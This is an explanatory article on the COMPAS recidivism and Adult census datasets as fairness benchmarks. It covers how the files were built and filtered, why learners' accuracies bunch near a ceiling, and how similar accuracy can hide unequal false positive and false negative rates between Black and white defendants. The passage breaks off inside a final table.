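# Fairness benchmarks on the COMPAS and Adult datasets and what accuracy comparisons miss

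## The two datasets and how they became fairness tests

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictive models treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to change them when they do. Lenders use such models to help decide on loans, and courts use them to help decide who can wait for trial at home. Researchers need data about people to test new methods, but few have access to a bank's or court's records, so they mostly use public datasets. Two of these have become the field's usual tests. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and researchers use it to predict which of them the police will arrest again within two years. Adult covers people who answered a US census survey in 1994, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014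 to mid-2021 and found that 118 used Adult, 81 used COMPAS and 35 used German Credit, the third most popular dataset.

Both datasets are tables with one row per person and one column per fact about that person. A learner is any method that builds a predictive model from examples, such as logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees. The model uses some columns, called features, to predict another column, called the label, which holds the recorded outcome. Researchers compare groups using columns such as race and sex, which are called protected attributes.

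### The COMPAS file

The COMPAS dataset takes its name from a product, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, which the company Northpointe (now Equivant) developed to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, reported in its 2016 investigation "Machine Bias" that Northpointe derives the scores from 137 questions, some of which defendants answer themselves, and does not disclose the calculation. Risk scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

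ProPublica reporters built the dataset to check COMPAS scores against people's later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office, looked up each person's criminal record on the county clerk's website through 1 April 2016, and added jail and prison records.

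Each row of the COMPAS data describes one defendant. The file that researchers usually download has 53 columns, according to the online case study *Predicting Crime*. These include the COMPAS scores, age, sex, race, the number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the current charge. The race column uses the sheriff's classification, which has six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. The label records whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. ProPublica counted offences that led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date.

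ProPublica used this data to evaluate Northpointe's score and reported that its errors differed between Black and white defendants. Most later researchers instead delete the commercial score and train their own model to predict new arrests directly from columns such as age, earlier offences and current charge. The file lacks the full set of questionnaire answers, and Northpointe has objected that it also omits several factors its software uses, as Fabris and colleagues note. A model trained on this data therefore doesn't reproduce COMPAS, and its accuracy isn't evidence about the commercial product.

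Two different measures are confusingly both called accuracy "on COMPAS". One is the accuracy of Northpointe's score, which Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated as 65.4 per cent by counting every medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. The other, reported in papers on new learners, is the accuracy of whatever model the researchers trained.

The number of people in "the COMPAS dataset" also varies from paper to paper, because ProPublica cut the file down in stages and later researchers cut it further.

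| People | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 18,610 | everyone with a COMPAS score from 2013 or 2014 |
| 11,757 | those whom the county scored before trial, as opposed to at parole or probation |
| 10,331 | the same, less 756 people whom ProPublica dropped for unclear reasons and 670 more without usable case records |
| 7,214 | those with two years of follow-up, or with a new arrest inside that time |
| 6,172 | those whose case ProPublica could match to the score, without ordinary traffic offences |
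| 5,278 | the 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants among the 6,172 |

ProPublica used the 7,214 people to count the score's errors, which takes only a score and an outcome for each person. Its rule for building this version contained a mistake that let in too many people with a new arrest. It used the 6,172 for a statistical model that also needed details of the case, so it included only people with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of their COMPAS assessment. Researchers who keep only the two largest racial groups from that set are left with 5,278 people.

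That last cut is common. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 69 publications that used COMPAS and could reconstruct how 59 of them handled race. Thirty-eight of these discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as it was. Fifty-three ended up with two groups. Much of this is probably because many fairness methods are easier to state and compare for two groups than for six. The cut also changes the prediction task slightly. In the full 7,214-person file, 45.1 per cent of people have a new arrest, compared with 46.6 per cent of its Black and white defendants, by ProPublica's counts. *FairSplit* (2026) keeps only Black and white defendants even though it compares groups by sex and age rather than race.

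### The Adult file

Adult began as a general test for learning algorithms. Barry Becker extracted it from US census data, and he and Ronny Kohavi, then working on data mining at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, donated it to a public dataset collection at the University of California, Irvine. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could refer to several sources. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) matched the rows against census records column by column and found that the data come from an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to produce the official US unemployment figures.

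Each row is one respondent. Becker kept people over 16 who reported some weekly working hours and more than $100 of income, which left 48,842 records. Each record has 14 attributes: age, type of employer, education (twice, as a category and as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship within the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, native country, and a column named "fnlwgt" whose precise meaning Fabris and colleagues found unclear. The usual protected attributes are sex (two categories) and race (five).

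The label in Adult is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, which was a high income in 1994. *The Adult dataset*, the University of Toronto's copy of the original notes, lists 23.93 per cent of people above that threshold and 76.07 per cent at or below it. Some researchers delete the rows that lack an employer type, an occupation or a country, about 7 per cent of the total, which leaves 45,222 people.

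### Training, testing and the basic measures

To test a learning algorithm on either dataset, a researcher splits the rows into training data and test data. The algorithm builds a model from the training data, including the labels. The researcher then runs the model on the test data without the labels and checks its predictions against them. Without the split, a model could do well by memorising its examples. Adult comes already split into 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. ProPublica published its COMPAS file for a journalistic analysis and did not split it, so researchers make their own split. Most models produce a probability, and a decision threshold, often one half, turns it into a yes or a no.

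Suppose a test set has 100 people, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. Each person has a label and a prediction, both of which can be positive or negative. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the people in each of the four combinations.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (prediction positive, label positive) | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| False positives (prediction positive, label negative) | 7 | 5 | 12 |
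| False negatives (prediction negative, label positive) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| True negatives (prediction negative, label negative) | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. Here it is 28 plus 48 out of 100, or 76 per cent. Whether that is good depends on the base rate, the share of a group whose label is positive. The base rate is 40 per cent overall, 46 per cent in group A and 34 per cent in group B. A constant predictor, which gives everyone the more common label, would label all 100 people negative and be right about 60 of them without using any features.

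Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, which two error rates measure separately. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label for whom the model predicts a positive one, 12 out of 60, or 20 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label for whom it predicts a negative one, 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive prediction who have a positive label, 28 out of 40, or 70 per cent. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while an official deciding how far to trust a list of high-risk defendants needs the positive predictive value.

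The remaining two measures compare the groups' predictions without using the label. In group A, 25 of 50 people receive a positive prediction, and in group B, 15 of 50 do. The demographic parity gap is the difference between those shares, 50 minus 30, or 20 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable predictions divided by that of the better-treated group. If a positive prediction is favourable, group B is worse off and the ratio is 30 over 50, or 0.60. If it is unfavourable, the favourable rates are 50 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B, so group A is worse off and the ratio is 0.71.

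This reversal matters here because a false positive is an undeserved burden on COMPAS but an undeserved advantage on Adult. A positive prediction on COMPAS means a predicted rearrest, which in a real court could help to keep someone in jail. On Adult it means a predicted high income, which researchers treat as a stand-in for something desirable, such as a loan.

Some researchers mistake which outcome is favorable on COMPAS. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that treat a prediction of high risk as the outcome a defendant would prefer, simply because the file codes it as "positive". One of the paper's authors had seen this several times when reviewing for leading machine learning conferences. Others avoid the mistake by recoding the labels. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes "no recidivism" the positive class on COMPAS,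 so that the positive class is the favorable outcome in both datasets. Its true positive rate on COMPAS therefore describes people with no new arrest, while most readers would expect it to describe people who were rearrested. The paper also reports gaps as absolute values, a common practice that does not show which group fared worse.

### How the files spread

Adult had been public for thirteen years before fairness researchers began using it. The earliest fairness paper that Ding and colleagues know of to use it was published in 2009 by Calders and colleagues, who chose it partly because it includes protected attributes. An earlier fairness paper had used German Credit, a smaller dataset of loans from a German bank, but that dataset became less popular. A 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues did more to make Adult popular. It introduced a way to re-encode data to achieve demographic parity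 while preserving as much other information as possible. The method became a standard baseline, so researchers who wanted to beat it had an obvious reason to use the same data.

The COMPAS dataset comes from a story ProPublica published in May 2016. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and academics were soon arguing over which definition of fairness was right. Because ProPublica had put its data online, anyone could test their preferred definition on the cases in dispute. Three years later, Barenstein thought the dataset was perhaps the most widely used in the field.

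Software packages then made both datasets easy to use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that Adult and COMPAS are two of the five datasets that ship with AI Fairness 360, a toolkit from IBM. Fairlearn, a similar package, offers Adult as a standard example. In Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a third package, one line of code loads 6,172 rows of COMPAS with ProPublica's exclusions already applied, so a researcher who loads the data this way doesn't have to decide whom to exclude.

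The two datasets have stayed in use partly because they are convenient, but Bao and colleagues put much of the blame on how the field publishes. A typical paper has to show that its proposed method beats others, so the data serve only as common ground for the comparison. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors repeat the experiment on it, and reviewers come to expect it. Bao and colleagues call leaving it out "a dangerous gamble", since a reviewer may reject the paper for not comparing against established benchmarks. Deadlines add to the pressure. Authors sometimes add an experiment during a rebuttal period of less than a week, which is enough time to download a free table of people with demographic labels but far too little to obtain court records and learn how the court works.

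This argument comes from inside the field and no survey of reviewers supports it, but the usage counts fit it well. Fabris and colleagues documented more than 200 datasets in fairness research, of which over 100 appeared in only one article each and only nine appeared in ten or more. The researchers also credit Adult and COMPAS with coming from real human processes, recording protected attributes, and having different base rates in different groups. Fairness methods need such differences to have something to work on. Using these datasets at least shows that nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm. Fabris and colleagues would still be sceptical of any claim of real-world significance based on them, and Bao and colleagues want researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic benchmark and to prefer well-designed simulations.

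That advice has had little effect so far. Li and colleagues compared large language models with older techniques as a basis for fairness interventions, which change the data, the training or the decision threshold with the aim of reducing a measured gap between groups. They built four of their six tasks from Adult and COMPAS, which they call well-established benchmarks. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene*, used both datasets to study fairness in models trained on artificial, privacy-protecting data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) relies mainly on newer census data but adds Adult and COMPAS to check that its results carry over. Of these four papers, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* moves furthest from the two datasets, replacing Adult with newer census data but keeping COMPAS.

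The many versions of Adult and COMPAS make results harder to compare, which weakens the argument for continuing to use the same two datasets. Li and colleagues list 48,842 people for Adult and 6,172 for COMPAS, while Angelozzi and Arcolezi, using the same IBM toolkit in the same year, list 47,621 and 5,050. Readers often cannot tell what differs between versions. In half of the 262 prediction experiments that Simson and colleagues checked, the researchers had not clearly stated which features they used.

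Simson and colleagues also measured the effects of such choices on a dataset of telemarketing calls from a Portuguese bank, which nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. The team trained 13 models on each version and ranked them separately by predictive performance and by a fairness measure based on gaps in error rates between groups. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The average correlation for the fairness rankings was 0.04, so the fairest model on one version could be among the least fair on another. The effect may be smaller or larger on COMPAS and Adult, but fairness results from differently prepared versions of the same dataset are weak grounds for preferring one method to another.

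## Why accuracy hardly changes from one learner to the next

On COMPAS and Adult, most learners' accuracy scores are within two or three percentage points of each other, and a rule that uses no information about individuals would achieve most of each score. Accuracy therefore gives little basis for ranking learners on these datasets, although it seems to rank them more consistently than fairness does in Simson and colleagues' bank data.

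A constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer, is already fairly accurate on both datasets. In the 7,214-person COMPAS file, predicting "no new arrest" for everyone is right 54.9 per cent of the time. On Adult, predicting an income of $50,000 or less for everyone is right 76.1 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 76 per cent would therefore be remarkable on COMPAS but no better than a constant prediction on Adult. The best models beat the constant predictor by about 12 points on COMPAS and about 11 on Adult.

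### People, formulas and short rules on COMPAS

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether the commercial COMPAS score predicts better than people with no training in criminal justice. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in the COMPAS dataset and wrote a short description of each, giving age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each person would reoffend within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Twenty people judged each defendant. A second group did the same task with the defendant's race added to the description.

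Bansak (2018) reports in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, a reanalysis of the same data, that individual participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote of the 20 participants who judged each defendant was right 67.0 per cent of the time, or 66.5 per cent when they knew the defendant's race. The commercial score was right for 65.2 per cent of the same defendants, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

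Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With only two features, age and the number of previous convictions, it reached 67 per cent accuracy, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*. Dressel and Farid contrast those two features with the 137 that COMPAS uses. The contrast is a little unfair because, as Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, relatively few of the items Northpointe collects count towards the overall risk score.

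Even a logistic regression is more complex than the task requires. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone et al., 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. One of its lists for COMPAS predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no new arrest for everyone else. Rule lists of this kind were right 66.5 per cent of the time, against 66.0 per cent for the commercial score. Using only age and earlier offences, CORELS found an even shorter list with comparable accuracy, which predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

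CORELS also produces a proof that no other list built from the same pieces does better on the training data, after a small penalty for each extra rule. The proof covers only rule lists, so a more flexible learner could still have been more accurate. Angelino and colleagues tried eight other learners, including random forests and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

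Holsinger and colleagues, most of whom work in or study the corrections system, object that Dressel and Farid made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained little besides known risk factors, whereas a judge has to pick those out of a thick file. Participants also got immediate feedback, which judges rarely do, and a $5 bonus for exceeding 65 per cent accuracy. Even so, the average individual did significantly worse than the commercial score, and only the pooled vote matched it. These objections are good reasons not to conclude that an untrained person could replace a risk score in court, but they do not affect the narrower finding that a two-feature formula does as well on this dataset as a commercial product.

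Some much higher scores on COMPAS deserve suspicion. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) reports 93 per cent accuracy using two columns, "event" and "end", which ProPublica does not define in its data repository. The paper interprets "end" as the number of days under observation, up to the first event or the end of the study. If so, a short observation period often means that the police arrested the person again, so the inputs reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict, a problem called leakage. No court could use such a model, because neither column has a value until the two years have passed.

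### Three decades of results on Adult

The *uci census codebook*, a copy of the notes released with Adult in 1996, lists error rates for 16 algorithms on 15,060 test rows. These rows exclude people with missing values, which lowers the accuracy floor slightly, to 75.2 per cent. Subtracting the error rates from 100 gives the accuracies below, shown next to 2025 results for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

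| Year | Learner | Accuracy on Adult (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar person) | 78.6 |
| 1996 | 1R (a rule using one column) | 80.5 |
| 1996 | Naive Bayes (treats the features as independent) | 83.9 |
| 1996 | C4.5 (a decision tree) | 84.5 |
| 1996 | NBTree (a decision tree combined with naive Bayes) | 85.9 |
| 1996 | Naive Bayes with a selected subset of features | 86.0 |
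| 2025 | XGBoost and LightGBM (gradient-boosted trees) | 87.45 |

The 2025 figures come from *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models*. The best accuracy in these two sources rose by 1.5 points in 29 years, and differences in how researchers prepared and split the data may account for some of that. Another version of the original notes, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, describes Adult as a "Hard domain with a nice number of records".

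The newest learners do no better on Adult. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels without further training. In the 2025 comparison, one such model, TabICL, scored 1.7 points below XGBoost, about the same as the best 1996 result. Another, TabPFN, scored slightly below the boosted trees, though it could use only 10,000 training rows.

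These models have improved on other tabular datasets. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports average accuracy of 86.2 per cent across 29 datasets for an improved TabPFN, against 84.4 per cent for XGBoost, and *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain over boosted trees at 2 to 4 points. *Light-Weight Benchmarks* found gains of mostly under one point on its four datasets, so the size of the improvement is in dispute. But if learners have improved in general and their scores on Adult have not, the most likely explanation is something about Adult.

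Large language models raise a further problem, because Adult has been on the web since the 1990s and they may have seen it in training. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave the older OpenAI models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the opening rows of the Adult file and asked them to continue. Both reproduced the next rows word for word, which they could not have done without having seen them. When the prompts started from a random place in the file, the researchers found no evidence of memorisation, probably because programmers often publish notebooks that print only the first few rows of a dataset. Such a result doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model may have memorised rows that no prompt happens to extract.

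To test whether this affects scores, Bordt and colleagues showed the models 20 labelled people and asked them to predict the income of another. With the original data, GPT-3.5 was right 78 per cent of the time and GPT-4 81 per cent. The researchers then renamed the columns, recoded the categories and rounded the numbers without changing the meaning. Accuracy fell to 75 and 79 per cent. The same changes shifted accuracy by at most one point on newer census data that resembles Adult, where the researchers found no memorised rows.

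Standard errors are about one point, so a fall of 2 or 3 points on Adult alone is weak evidence. But four other well-known tables showed the same pattern, and the average fall on memorised tables was 6 points. Even a 2-point inflation would exceed all the progress on Adult since 1996. It would also matter because the scores are so close to a constant predictor's. On the reworded data, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than a constant predictor. Logistic regression, trained on the full training data, scored 86 per cent.

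### Why the scores bunch together

Accuracy hardly changes partly because only a few features carry much information, and every competent learner finds them. On COMPAS they are age and earlier offences. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) found that these two dominate both the commercial score and the judgments of Dressel and Farid's participants. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) retrained a COMPAS model with a different feature left out each time. Removing either sex or the type of charge (misdemeanour or felony) had very little effect on the error. On Adult, the single-column rule of 1996 closed about half the accuracy gap between the constant predictor and that year's best learner. Some of the remaining columns, such as the two for education, largely repeat each other.

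A learner also cannot separate people who look the same in the data. The feature-selection study sorts COMPAS defendants into three age bands, two sexes, two degrees of charge, three bands of earlier offences and three lengths of stay in jail. That allows 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 kinds of defendant, with an average of 49 people in each if we count the 5,278 Black and white defendants. Suppose that 20 of the 49 people in one group have a new arrest and 29 do not. A model has to give all 49 the same prediction, so it makes the fewest errors by predicting no new arrest, which is wrong for 20 of them. A larger neural network or a better training method cannot reduce that number, because only a new feature, or a finer version of an old one, could tell the 20 from the 29.

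Errors in the label lower the scores further. If clerks recorded the wrong outcome for a random 5 per cent of people, a model that predicted every true outcome would score only 95 per cent. A model that was right about the true outcome 70 per cent of the time would score 68 per cent, because correct predictions for 3.5 per cent of people would be marked wrong and incorrect predictions for 1.5 per cent would be marked right. On COMPAS the label is a new arrest, which is an imperfect proxy for a new offence. Accuracy alone cannot show how much of the unexplained variation comes from recording errors and how much from the unpredictability of people's lives.

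### Estimating the ceiling

These causes together set an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy that any model could reach with the given features and label. If p is the true probability of a positive label among people with the same feature values, the best possible model predicts the more likely label for them and is right with probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. The ceiling is the average of this probability over everyone.

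The highest accuracy that any learner can reach on a dataset can be surprisingly low. If a third of defendants had a 30 per cent chance of a new arrest, a third 45 per cent and a third 70 per cent, a model that always predicted the more likely outcome would be right for 70, 55 and 70 per cent of the three groups, or 65 per cent overall. An accuracy of 67 per cent on COMPAS could therefore be close to the highest that its columns allow.

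Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so researchers estimate the accuracy ceiling indirectly. Where many people share the same features, as in the 108 groups above, researchers can count the people with the less common label in each group. No model could make fewer errors than that total on the same file. The method fails on Adult, whose notes list only six duplicate or conflicting records among 48,842. Nearly every row is unique, so a model could in principle memorise them all, but that would not show how accurate it would be on new people.

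Another method starts from the nearest-neighbour rule. With unlimited data, the most similar person in the training set would have exactly the same features and so the same p. The two people's labels would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the nearest-neighbour error in this case is at most 2E(1 − E), where E is the lowest error that any model could reach. The nearest-neighbour error on Adult was 21.42 per cent in 1996. Solving 2E(1 − E) = 0.2142 gives E = 0.122, which puts the ceiling on accuracy at about 87.8 per cent.

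That estimate is very close to the 87.45 per cent of the best boosted trees, but it is not a firm limit. The 1996 training set had 30,162 people, so a person's nearest neighbour was often not very similar. Poor matches increase the nearest-neighbour error and make the ceiling look lower than it is. A different similarity measure would also change the result.

The best accuracy so far is a lower bound on the ceiling, give or take sampling error. Learners as different as rule lists, logistic regression and boosted trees all stop at about the same accuracy, so the ceiling is probably not far above that. They could all be missing the same complicated pattern, but three decades of attempts on Adult make that less likely.

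### How much of a gap is luck

A test set is a sample, so a different sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is a and the test set has n people, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy.

Holding back 40 per cent of the 5,278 Black and white COMPAS defendants gives a test set of 2,112. For a model with 67 per cent accuracy, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 2,112), or 1.02 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is plus or minus 2 points. Most published differences between learners on COMPAS are smaller than that. The same share of Adult is 19,537 people, which narrows the interval to about plus or minus half a point at 87 per cent accuracy. A one-point lead could therefore easily be luck on COMPAS but is unlikely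 to be on Adult.

The formula also explains most of the variation among Dressel and Farid's participants, whose individual accuracies ran from 38 to 80 per cent. Each participant judged only 50 defendants, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. If 400 people all had a true accuracy of 62 per cent, chance alone would spread their scores from roughly 41 to 83 per cent.

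Comparing two models person by person on the same test set is more precise than comparing their overall accuracies. Some defendants are hard for every model to predict, so a test set that happens to contain many of them lowers every model's accuracy. When Angelino and colleagues divided the COMPAS data into ten parts and tested on each in turn, accuracy varied far more between parts than between algorithms. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by counting only the people on whom the two models disagree.

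Suppose two models give different predictions for 211 of the 2,112 test defendants. Because only two predictions are possible, exactly one model is right about each of these people. If the first is right about 127 of them and the second about 84, the first leads by 43 people, or 2 percentage points. If the models were tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so a 2-point lead would be weak evidence that the first model is more accurate. When both are tested on the same people, the standard error is √211 / 2,112, or 0.7 points, so the lead is almost three standard errors.

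Bansak's reanalysis shows how much the choice of test defendants can matter. He trained logistic regression and boosted trees on the Broward County data and compared their accuracy with that of the participants' pooled vote, which was 67.0 per cent. When he drew a new set of 1,000 test defendants each time, the vote's accuracy fell within the models' 95 per cent intervals. When he tested the models on the same 1,000 defendants that the participants had judged, the vote's accuracy fell below the intervals. The second set of intervals reflects only variation in the training data, so this result shows that the models did better on those 1,000 people, but not whether they would do better on another 1,000. Bansak calls the evidence limited and perhaps inconclusive.

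Comparing many models also makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models, which make 153 pairs. If all 18 were equally accurate, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would still find a significant difference in about eight of those pairs.

### Other data and finer measures

Dressel and Farid's results come from one dataset with a handful of useful columns, so the plateau in accuracy cannot support a general conclusion about predicting reoffending by algorithm. They said the results cast significant doubt on the whole effort, and *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have cited the study to argue that statistical risk tools are no more accurate than lay people in court. Later experiments count against so general a conclusion.

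Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the original experiment and got similar results. Participants who received feedback were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the commercial score and 68 per cent for a new logistic regression. They then ran the experiment on three other sets of cases, and the algorithms outperformed the participants on all three.

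One of these sets also came from Broward County, but the task was to predict an arrest for a violent offence, which happened to only 11 per cent of defendants. The commercial score and the logistic regression were both right 89 per cent of the time. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it, because they greatly overestimated the risk. The algorithms' advantage over the participants is less impressive than it sounds, since predicting no such arrest for every defendant would also have been right 89 per cent of the time.

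The other two sets came from states that use a different risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). They had ten more facts about each person, on subjects such as employment, education and drug use. Adding these facts barely changed the accuracy of the logistic regression, but it improved the model's ranking of people by risk, which Lin and colleagues measured with the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

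Accuracy did not reflect the improvement because it depends only on which side of the decision threshold each prediction falls. In the LSI-R data, few people had an estimated risk above 50 per cent, with or without the extra facts. Raising someone's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent could matter a great deal to a parole officer, but the prediction would still be "no" and the accuracy would stay the same. The small differences in accuracy between learners in published comparisons may therefore come partly from the measure as well as from the data.

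Measures finer than accuracy also separate people from algorithms on the original COMPAS cases, though AUC does so only weakly. Equivant defended its score by saying that it meets an AUC standard of 0.70 for risk assessments, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but Bansak calculated that pooled lay judgments reach 0.709. The probability estimates differ more clearly. Bansak treated the share of the 20 judges who predicted reoffending as the crowd's estimate of the risk, and compared it with how often such defendants reoffended. The crowd was overconfident because the judges were too often nearly unanimous about people whose outcomes were uncertain. The estimates from logistic regression and boosted trees were much closer to the real rates.

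The practical difference was largest in the LSI-R set, where only 9 per cent of people returned to prison. Lin and colleagues gave participants all 15 facts about each person and no feedback. The half of the cases that participants rated riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who returned to prison, barely better than picking at random. The half that LSI-R rated riskiest contained 74 per cent, and the logistic regression's riskiest half contained 80 per cent.

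## How equal accuracy can go with unequal errors

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives the same, so two groups can have similar accuracy even if one group's errors are mostly false positives and the other's are mostly false negatives. ProPublica found this pattern among Black and white defendants in Broward County, and its finding started the argument that made COMPAS famous.

### ProPublica's counts

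ProPublica treated every medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest and compared those predictions with two years of arrest records. The first four rows below are its counts for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in the 7,214-person file. The other rows are calculated from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True negatives (low score, no new arrest) | 990 | 1,139 |
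| False positives (higher score, no new arrest) | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives (low score, new arrest) | 532 | 461 |
| True positives (higher score, new arrest) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS's accuracy for Black and white defendants differs by about three points, but it more often overestimated the risk of rearrest for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.8 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had given a low score to 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* described the mistakes as occurring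 at roughly the same rate for both groups but being of very different kinds.

Chance cannot explain the pattern. The difference in accuracy is about two and a half times its standard error, and the difference in false positive rates is about 13 times its standard error. The mistake in ProPublica's follow-up rule doesn't explain the pattern either. Barenstein found that the mistake inflates the base rate and changes the predictive values but has little effect on error rates or accuracy.

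These numbers are easy to misdescribe by dividing by the wrong total. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a higher score. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica instead gave these figures as the percentages of higher-risk defendants who "were misclassified". Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher score, 805 (37 per cent) had no new arrest, compared with 349 of 854 white defendants (41 per cent), which reverses the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes the same mistake when it defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to be positive.

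Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as predictions of rearrest, which raises the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the company's user guide groups medium and high scores together as the ones that interest supervision agencies. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The disparity is large at either cut-off, but counting only high scores makes it larger as a ratio, which rose from about two to about three, and smaller as a difference, which fell from 21 percentage points to 11.

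Part of the gap comes from differences in age and criminal record. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova (2017) found in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the odds of a higher score were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Questionnaire answers missing from the public file could account for some or all of the remaining gap, so this result doesn't show that the score responds to race itself.

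### How different errors give similar totals

Accuracy is a weighted average of how well a model does on people with a positive label and on people with a negative label. The weights are the shares of the two kinds of people:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

The true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.514 × 0.720 + 0.486 × 0.552 = 0.638 for Black defendants and 0.394 × 0.523 + 0.606 × 0.765 = 0.670 for white defendants. Among defendants who had a new arrest, COMPAS was more accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among those who did not, it was less accurate for Black defendants. These differences largely cancel in overall accuracy.

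Accuracy, the number that most papers report, can stay almost the same when the mix of false positives and false negatives changes substantially. If the score had made errors among Black defendants at the rates it made them among white defendants, there would have been about 421 false positives instead of 805, and 907 false negatives instead of 532. Total errors would have fallen only from 1,337 to 1,328, and accuracy would have risen from 63.8 to 64.1 per cent.

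A higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate offset each other best in overall accuracy when the base rate is near one half, because people with positive and negative labels then have nearly equal weight. When the positive label is rare, accuracy mostly measures how well the model does on people with a negative label. ProPublica's counts for Northpointe's separate violent reoffending score show the difference.

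| Violent reoffending | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| False positive rate | 38.1% | 18.5% |
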